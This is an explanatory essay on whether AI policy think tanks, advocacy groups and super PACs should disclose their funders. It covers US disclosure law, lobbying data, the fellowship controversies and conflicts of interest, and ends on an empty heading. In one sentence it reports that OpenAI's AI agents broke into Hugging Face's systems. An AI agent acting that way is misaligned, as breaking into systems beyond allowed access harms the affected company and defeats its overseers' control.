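# Should AI policy think tanks and advocacy groups disclose their funders?

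## What AI policy groups must reveal about their money

Foundations, technology companies, investors and wealthy individuals fund the think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that work on AI law in the United States, and the two main camps accuse each other of hiding or playing down their funding sources. Critics of AI safety groups, which want stricter rules for the technology, point to donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and often gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The donor they name most is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Safety advocates point to company-funded trade associations and to Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology investors.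 POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes the head of one safety group as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the industry's gifts to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections at over $180 million. The camps overlap more than these accusations suggest. That total counts Anthropic as industry, but Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

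### The legal forms and their filings

How much a group must reveal about its donors depends more on its legal form than on who the donors are. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits their lobbying and bars them from election campaigns. A charity must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year and let anyone inspect it. One attachment, Schedule B, lists large donors. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the ordinary threshold at $5,000 a year. A charity that gets at least a third of its support from the public can list only donors whose gifts also exceed 2 percent of its total contributions. A think tank that qualifies and raises $10 million can therefore leave out anyone who gave $200,000 or less.

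The IRS receives the names on that schedule, but the public copy shows only the sums, without names or addresses. There is a small exception. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, contributors' names are public if a group gives them in its original application for tax exemption. A researcher looking into a new group might start with that application.

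Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some election work. Trade associations, which companies fund to speak for their industry, mostly fall under section 501(c)(6). Both file Form 990, but since a 2020 rule change neither has to give its donors' names even to the IRS. On Schedule B they write "N/A" in place of each name, and the amount beside it stays public. They must still keep the names on record and give them to the IRS if it asks.

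Private foundations must disclose much more. A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one person, family or company and gives it away in grants. Its tax return, Form 990-PF, is public, including the full donor schedule with names. The return also lists the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant made that year.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it acts independently of candidates. It reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and federal election law requires it to identify every donor who gives more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and the sum. Congress never tied that figure to inflation. In an election year a super PAC files either quarterly or monthly, so its donors' names come out within weeks. (The IRS has a $200 threshold of its own, for certain political organizations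 that report to it on a separate form.)

Lobbying disclosure rules apply to all these types of organization. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company, charity or association must register once it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on federal lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives both figures, which took effect in January 2025 and change every four years with consumer prices. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and over any three months spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, with totals of $5,000 or more rounded to the nearest $10,000.

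### The same $1 million by five routes

Suppose a donor gives $1 million on March 1, 2026, and every organization that handles the money passes it on within the month and keeps its books by the calendar year. Their 2026 tax returns are due in mid-May 2027, or in mid-November with an automatic extension.

| Route | What the public can see | When | Original source named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) To a super PAC | The donor's name, the sum and the date, in the FEC report | April 15, 2026 (April 20 for a monthly filer) | Yes |
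| (b) To a 501(c)(4), which passes it to a super PAC | The 501(c)(4)'s name in the FEC report; later, a tax return showing $1 million from "N/A" | April 2026; the return between May and November 2027 | No |
| (c) To a trade association | At most the sum on the tax return; the company's name in lobbying filings if it helps direct the lobbying | Lobbying filings from April 20, 2026; the return between May and November 2027 | Sometimes, without the sum |
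| (d) From a private foundation to a think tank | The foundation's name, the think tank's name, the sum and the purpose | Between May and November 2027 | Yes, through the foundation's own donor schedule |
| (e) Through a donor-advised fund to a charity | The fund sponsor's name, the charity's name and the sum | Between May and November 2027 | No |

Only route (a) was certain to make the donor's name public before the election of November 3, 2026. Route (c) could also do so, but only for a company that helped direct the association's lobbying, and it would not disclose the amount. The FEC report in route (b) was just as prompt, but a voter learns very little from the organization it named. Federal law forbids a donor to make a political contribution in someone else's name, so a donor cannot simply use the 501(c)(4) as a front. But a donor generally does not break this law by giving to the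 group's general funds and letting its managers decide how to use them. Public First Action took this route with at least $5.5 million from donors it has not named, as Transformer reported, while Leading the Future disclosed its own donors. Campaign lawyers call this dark money, meaning election spending whose original source is not public, and it is common in Washington well outside AI.

Route (c) is the hardest to predict. Part of a company's payment may be a fee for services, which is not a contribution and does not appear on Schedule B. Lobbying filings can help, because an association must list as an "affiliated organization" any member that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and also actively participates in planning or supervising it. Paying does not by itself count as participating. The U.S. House of Representatives guidance gives the example of an association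 with 100 members that each pay $30,000 a month toward lobbying. One member attends the annual meeting, submits its legislative priorities and answers the lobbyists' occasional questions, but the association does not have to list it. In another example, the association has only 20 members and lobbying is a large part of its work, and a seat on the board is enough to require that a member be listed.

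An association need not list even an active member on the form if its public website already shows the company as a member or contributor and the registration gives the address of that page. This exception does not apply when the member plans or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part," which the guidance puts at roughly 20 percent. When a domestic company is listed, the filing gives its name and address but no amount. If the company lobbies in its own right, it must add the lobbying share of its dues to its own quarterly total, so that total may include some of the $1 million, combined with the company's other lobbying spending.

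With a donor-advised fund, route (e), a donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants from the account. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, reported that sponsors held more than $327 billion as of 2024 and handled about a quarter of all individual giving in the country. Legally, the grant comes from the sponsor, so the charity that receives the $1 million lists the sponsor on its donor schedule, and the sponsor's return lists the grant without identifying whose account it came from. The money may also have sat in the account for years, so even the grant's date is weak evidence of when the donor decided anything.

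The disclosure rules do not consistently favor either side of the dispute over AI. A foundation grant to a safety think tank leaves a public record showing a name and an amount, though the record can arrive 20 months late. A technology company's dues to a trade association may leave no such record. But in the election spending of Public First Action and Leading the Future, the safety side's money was less visible than the industry's. A wealthy individual on either side can stay anonymous by giving to a think tank through a donor-advised fund, or by using a 501(c)(4) for almost anything else. Any of these groups can publish more than the law requires.

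### What lobbying filings show about AI

Two counts show a steep rise since 2022 in the number of organizations lobbying on AI. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, found 460 in 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before, and 462 in just part of 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. In *Generative Influence*, written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulating AI, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted just over 300 clients in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2025. Their 2022 count is higher than the roughly 160 organizations that OpenSecrets' growth rate implies, probably in part because they also searched the filings for data centers and autonomous vehicles.

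Their year-by-year count of individual lobbyists is more complete:

| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

A single mention of AI in one filing is enough to be counted in this table, so it shows how widespread lobbying on AI is, not how much effort goes into it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce leads the 2025 list with 91 lobbyists, all of whom also work on other issues. The method also misses some AI lobbying, since a company that writes "energy infrastructure" in its filing may well mean data centers.

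These figures do not list safety groups separately. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. In 2025, corporations and their trade groups had 5,016 pairings and all other clients had 1,094, or 18 percent of the total. Those other clients include unions and universities as well as advocacy organizations, so the safety groups' share must be well below 18 percent. The count does not measure what they spent.

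Dollar figures are available for the companies' lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

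The third-quarter figure for the other three companies is harder to use. POGO, the news arm of a government watchdog, put OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent on the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in The Next Web add up to $4.4 million, so the two counts evidently include different things. Adding the fees that outside firms report to a company's reported total, which already includes them, would produce a higher number, but it is unclear whether that happened here. In POGO's own series, spending was 61 percent higher than a year earlier and has totaled about $37 million since the start of 2024. That is roughly a fifth of the $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center counted in political gifts, so anyone who looks only at lobbying reports will miss most of the industry's political money.

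The totals also don't show what a company asked for. Each report gives one sum for all the client's federal lobbying, so Meta's $5.9 million covers every subject on which it lobbied. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some companies favor more oversight of AI than others, but the totals don't distinguish money spent supporting a safety bill from money spent opposing it.

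The filings omit a good deal of influence. The Act's definition of lobbying excludes advertisements that urge citizens to call their representatives and lobbying of state governments, where much AI legislation begins. Testimony to a congressional committee and published reports do not count as lobbying contacts, which exempts a large part of what think tanks do. The 20 percent rule also exempts some paid work. In one U.S. House of Representatives example, a lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent of his and contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

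The Act's largest omission about who funds whom comes from how Congress defined a client. When a coalition hires lobbyists, the coalition is the client and its members are not. The Data Center Coalition, for example, lobbied the White House in 2025, and Tanglis and O'Grady point out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both members. Similarly, a safety group need not list a foundation that only donates to it, because the Act treats that role as passive. A congressional aide who looks up either client will find its lobbyists, issues and quarterly total. To learn who funds the client, the aide has to check whether its website says so or wait for tax returns, which may not name the donor either.

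## When a funder's interests become a conflict of interest

An aide who does find out who funds a group still has to decide whether it matters. A conflict of interest exists when a group or its funder stands to gain from the advice the group gives, whether or not anyone has distorted the advice. The argument for disclosure needs more than that. It has four premises:

1. The funder has a stake in the policy.
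2. The funder's money changes what recipients study or say.
3. The audience does not know about the money.
4. Knowing would help the audience judge the advice.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. For instance, if the money doesn't affect a group's advice, disclosing it could lead people to discount good advice.

### The fellows and the think tanks

Much of the dispute over AI safety money goes back to reports that POLITICO published in late 2023. The first, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Horizon pays technology specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows.

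Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks directly. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both grants. Open Philanthropy also provided almost all the funding for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded, with $55 million before the center's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021.

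Two months later, Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported on a similar program with industry money. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Two of those offices already had Horizon fellows.

| | Horizon fellows | AAAS AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave about 35%; foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest |
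| Financial link to AI companies | Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | Five donors are AI companies |
| Who chose the fellows | Horizon | AAAS |
| Senate offices included | Heinrich, Rounds, Young, Blumenthal | Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly, the Banking Committee |
| Sums missing from the reports | Open Philanthropy's later spending on the fellows | Each company's contribution |

The two pots of money were not even fully separate, as Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start its program.

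### Who stands to gain

The five companies have an obvious commercial stake in AI law. Open Philanthropy's stake is less clear. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy official working on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no equity, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees.

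These ties matter only if the policies would help the companies. The test case in 2023 was licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that few companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench those few. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and give smaller ones an advantage. If every developer needs a license, the fixed costs hurt small firms most, but if the law exempts small firms, Levine has a point. The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

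Moskovitz pledged in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake itself, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That largely answers the charge of personal enrichment, but the institution may still have a conflict, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares can give away more money when Anthropic does well. Critics still argue that the safety donors promote rules that favor Anthropic, a charge on which Coefficient Giving declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

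The problem could soon extend well beyond one donor. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

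Open Philanthropy had another kind of interest, in seeing its beliefs put into practice. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it said it funded both research and efforts to influence policy in order to reduce potential catastrophes from AI. It also said it did not know whether tighter American and European regulation would make such catastrophes more or less likely. A strong conviction is not in itself a conflict of interest, or every charity with a mission would have one, but a senator might still reasonably want to know about it.

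### What the money changes

RAND told POLITICO that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET said it had complete discretion over its choice of research projects and its recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasize AI's present harms. Even so, a center with one dominant donor has a reason to stay close to that donor's interests. RAND's reply covers only its analysis and findings, and a funder that chooses the research question may not need to influence those.

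Bordelon made roughly this argument in an interview with Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He said Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond a subject area, but gave so much money that think tanks began to repeat one another about existential risk, and policy experts who disagreed were reluctant to say so on the record. This is plausible, and some RAND employees voiced similar worries at an internal meeting, but it is a reporter's impression from private conversations. Comparing what the think tanks published before and after the grants would provide much better evidence.

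The most specific accusation concerns President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about it in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited POLITICO's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting rules. He added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role, name everyone there who had worked on the order, and identify staff whom any other organization had paid since January 2021. A RAND spokesperson had earlier described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

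Cruz's letter is better evidence of RAND's influence on the order than of Open Philanthropy's influence on RAND. It wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," when Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. Much of the rest is about social media censorship, which has nothing to do with the grants. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before they took up the subject at RAND. POLITICO described both as prominent effective altruists, so they probably didn't need a grant to persuade them. More likely, the money gave people who already held these views more staff and time to develop and promote them, which is still influence but is different from paying for a conclusion.

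Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act in 2026 raise the same difficulty. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. But the government, not a donor, paid Buchanan's salary by reimbursing Georgetown every month. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

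No one has identified a clause in a bill that a congressional fellow shaped to favor a funder. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks," though it also said it valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two fellows' profiles mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists support, but other fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

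The AAAS program has a similar weakness. According to AAAS, the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. But the idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, and he raised the money from companies run by his friends. Mundie said he acted entirely on his own initiative. POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* also credited a campaign led by IBM and Meta with getting key lawmakers to soften their warnings about AI. One of them, Representative Ted Lieu, had gone from being "freaked out" by advanced AI to doubting that Congress needed to crack down on it, but he may have changed his mind for other reasons. The claim that the campaign swayed lawmakers should meet the same standard of proof as the claim that Open Philanthropy's grants changed RAND's advice.

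### What the public could already see

The claim that nobody knew about the money is the weakest part of the case against Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and Cruz's letter cites its web pages as a source for the figure on RAND. POLITICO found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's website.

The best-known attempt to add up the money is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how people talk about technology and maps the organizations that work on existential risk from AI. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* gives her total since 2014 as half a billion dollars, based on effective altruist funders' websites and public donation databases. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that her total had passed $1 billion by November 2025. A newer figure of $2.879 billion can't be compared directly with these because it includes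 projected grants, which may affect how people behave but haven't been received. Only the part that comes from published grants can be checked grant by grant.

Even published grants are difficult to add up, because many pay for several kinds of work. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants with some connection to AI governance and estimated that 11 of them put less than 35 percent of the money into that subject. Counting those grants in full would overstate the total for AI governance. Weiss-Blatt's map also includes entries as different as university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate.

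Still, she could not have drawn her map without the funders' disclosures. Nobody could map technology companies' payments to their trade associations in the same detail. Comparing the two camps by their publicly known funding therefore penalizes the camp that discloses more.

Disclosure was incomplete, though. Levine would not tell POLITICO how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows beyond the original grant, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when asked how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, so the public cannot tell whose money that was. In April 2023, Alstott sent a licensing proposal to other policy groups and asked them to keep it off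 the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. RAND said the request was made because the draft was not final.

Even when a grant is made public, the person who hears the advice may not know about it. A senator listening to testimony is unlikely to look up the witness's funders. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He thought paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the connection to Open Philanthropy. The AAAS fellows' backers were known by name, but an aide working alongside a fellow would not have learned from Bordelon's report how much each company paid.

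### What an audience can do with the information

Knowing who paid for an argument doesn't show whether it is right. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it." His logic is correct, but legislators often can't evaluate technical claims themselves. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center policy group, recalled aides coming to him with no instructions except that their boss wanted to do something on AI. Aides in that position have to decide whom to trust. Hammond noted that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts and an obvious commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. An aide who knows about that interest can still listen to Nvidia and also find someone to check what it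 says.

The test gives nearly the same result for Horizon and AAAS. Tim Stretton of POGO called both arrangements a conflict of interest. His description of Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" fits the AAAS donors, which are companies with a more direct stake, better than it fits a foundation. But neither set of reports shows that the money changed a fellow's advice, and both leave out sums that a colleague would want to know. The test gives no grounds to condemn either program, but it does support asking both to tell the host office and the public who paid for each fellow and how much.

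Some critics think that disclosure is not enough. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation openly described two of its technology fellows as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, called this probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. If Graves is right, the remedy is to fund fellows with different money or bar them from working on the funder's issues. Stretton took a similar view of fellows. TechCongress, another fellowship program, now refuses corporate money. Several people on both sides of the argument say they would prefer that Congress hire its own experts. Researchers have tested in experiments whether disclosure improves the judgment of aides who continue to rely on outsiders.

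### Two different objections to safety money

Scholars of AI's present-day harms and opponents of AI regulation both attack effective altruist funding, but they want different things. Raji fears that Congress will neglect bias, privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared Open Philanthropy's network with that of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and called it "the same playbook." Winters (2022) recounted in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office while he was heavily invested in AI companies.

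The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres go further, arguing that the wealthy people who warn of extinction and the ones who promise an AI utopia draw on the same family of ideologies. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (September 2026), Torres warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies themselves draw attention to hypothetical future risks to fend off regulation, whereas tobacco companies did it by sowing doubt about the evidence. A full list of donors would satisfy none of these critics, because they object to a few rich people or companies setting the agenda at all.

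David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, specifically targets the safety groups, which he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex." He has cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence that they manufactured public distrust of AI. As a sign of their effect, he pointed to polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure what donors achieved. Sacks has investments of his own and has launched an AI super PAC, so the question of a funder's stake applies to him too.

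The attack became official in September 2026, when the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian," according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The administration's stated objection is that safety rules would let China overtake the United States. That is a disagreement about policy, and it would remain even if every safety group disclosed all its donors. The campaign does not seem to have worked so far. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

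### Universities, California and Britain

Technology companies also fund the academics who study them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for health research. They looked at computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The companies have a clear stake in the research, and the need to trace the money suggests that students and readers often don't know about it. But this finding doesn't show that professors with such funding reach different conclusions from those without it.

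California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The bill led to accusations of conflicts of interest on both sides. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools. Critics said he would profit if the bill passed. Hendrycks gave up his equity and challenged the bill's venture capital opponents to do the same. One of those opponents, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had backed a startup led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote that the bill would harm academic research and open-source software. Hendrycks and Li both had a financial interest, but legislators could weigh their expertise and arguments separately. Giving up the equity removed Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan,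 but it could not show whether the stake had ever affected his views.

POLITICO reported in 2023 that researchers with ties to effective altruism and a focus on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. A list of grants would not reveal who belongs to a movement. A government that wanted the public to know about such ties would have to ask its advisers about their affiliations as well as their income, which raises harder questions about privacy.

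## Which names, sums and dates a full disclosure would include

A full disclosure names the original source of each gift, whether a person or a company, and gives its sum, date and purpose. A group can leave out most of what a reader needs and still truthfully say that it discloses its funders. Most groups in the AI debate publish only some of these details.

### Member lists without sums

NetChoice, a trade association that has sued several states over their internet laws, lists its member companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, on its website. Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group, publishes a similar list of corporate partners. Neither publishes how much each company pays. Both groups opposed California's SB 1047, and safety advocates tend to treat them as speaking for the largest companies on their lists. Chamber of Progress says on its website that its partners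 have no vote or veto over its positions.

A group may worry about losing a company that provides half its budget, even if the company has no veto over its work. A list of logos doesn't show whether a company provides 2 percent of the budget or 50 percent. If the group published even rough ranges for each contribution, a legislator could see the difference.

### A large gift and a European register

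The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens worth about $660 million. Few people knew the size of the gift until POLITICO reported it in March 2024. The institute now names Buterin and the sum on its website, but for most of the time since the gift, legislators who heard from the institute would have badly underestimated its resources. The price of such tokens can change enormously within weeks, so the sum means little without the date of the valuation.

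Lobbyists must join the European Union's Transparency Register before they can meet senior EU officials. Nonprofits on the register must give their total budget and name any contributor who supplies more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of that budget. These rules might have brought Buterin's gift to light earlier, but in March 2023, almost two years after the gift, Reuters relied on the register to describe the institute as funded primarily by Elon Musk's foundation. Each entry covers a single financial year, so a reader can easily miss a very large gift from a different year.

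The 10 percent threshold also favors large organizations. A think tank with a budget of €20 million can leave out a donor who gave €1.9 million, while one with a budget of €200,000 must name a donor who gave €21,000.

Companies on the EU Transparency Register estimate their annual lobbying costs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, added up the entries in October 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. Registrants don't have to report how much they spend on each law, so the entries don't show what technology companies or safety groups spent on lobbying over the AI Act.

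### A coalition that left out its sponsor

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advocates for children, had promoted rival California ballot initiatives on AI and child safety. In January 2026 they united behind a single measure, which Common Sense Media announced publicly. The measure included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. It was later put aside in favor of negotiations with the state legislature. A new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, then began asking child-safety organizations for their endorsement.

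The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI "entirely funded" the coalition and that many of the coalition's supporters did not know this. According to Gizmodo, the coalition's website and outreach did not mention OpenAI. OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance the legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Futurism reported that at least two organizations withdrew their support when they found out, and one organizer called it "a very grimy feeling." OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions.

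In OpenAI's defense, its support for the policy was already public. A flyer in February had also mentioned its funding in fine print, according to Mysterium VPN, a software company that summarized the Standard's reporting. The Standard called the coalition's priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial," as quoted in Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. But the organizations were lending their reputations to a campaign, and a disclosure in newspapers in January does little to inform an organizer who opens an email in March. The withdrawals are good evidence that the sponsor's name mattered to at least some of the organizations.

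### How much Leading the Future raised

Campaign ads in the 2026 midterms also gave voters few clues to the funders' interests. Koltai (2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Money from Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." The super PACs of its rival, Public First Action, also tailored their ads to each party's voters.

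Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, and the Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed its donors in a complaint to the FEC:

- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million.
- Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.
- The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

These add up to about $125 million, which is also Koltai's total, but that figure is probably $50 million too high. When a firm like Andreessen Horowitz makes a political gift, federal rules often require the committee to attribute the money to the firm's owners as well, so the same dollars can appear on more than one line. Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project for tracking political money, puts Leading the Future's receipts at $75.1 million, which is the total if the founders' $50 million and the firm's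 $50 million are the same money. The lower figure is also close to the sum of what Leading the Future spent and what it had left. It had paid out about $52 million by early November and finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. If the Campaign Legal Center's later total of over $180 million in industry gifts relies on the same list, it is too high by the same amount.

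In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Six months later, Citation Needed counted only $80.8 million for Leading the Future and its two main affiliates, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Some of the roughly $59 million difference may have been pledges, and Brockman later withdrew a planned gift. Some may have gone to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that Leading the Future helps fund, but the public can't tell how much.

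Build American AI campaigns against stricter regulation and has reportedly paid social media influencers to promote the American AI industry. Transformer thought the group "almost certainly" had donors besides Leading the Future, but noted that it was not the network's main tool for influencing elections. In July, Citation Needed argued that passing money through several committees, and through Build American AI, obscures its original source. That criticism is fair for Build American AI, but when Leading the Future gives $20 million to Think Big, both committees report the transfer to the FEC, and a patient reader can trace the money to its donors.

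Even when the names are accurate, people can dispute whose money it was. The Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity," and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, as a federal contractor, may not make such gifts, so the money came from a technically separate company called Perplex AI. Voters can at least see these names and judge for themselves.

### The donors behind Public First Action

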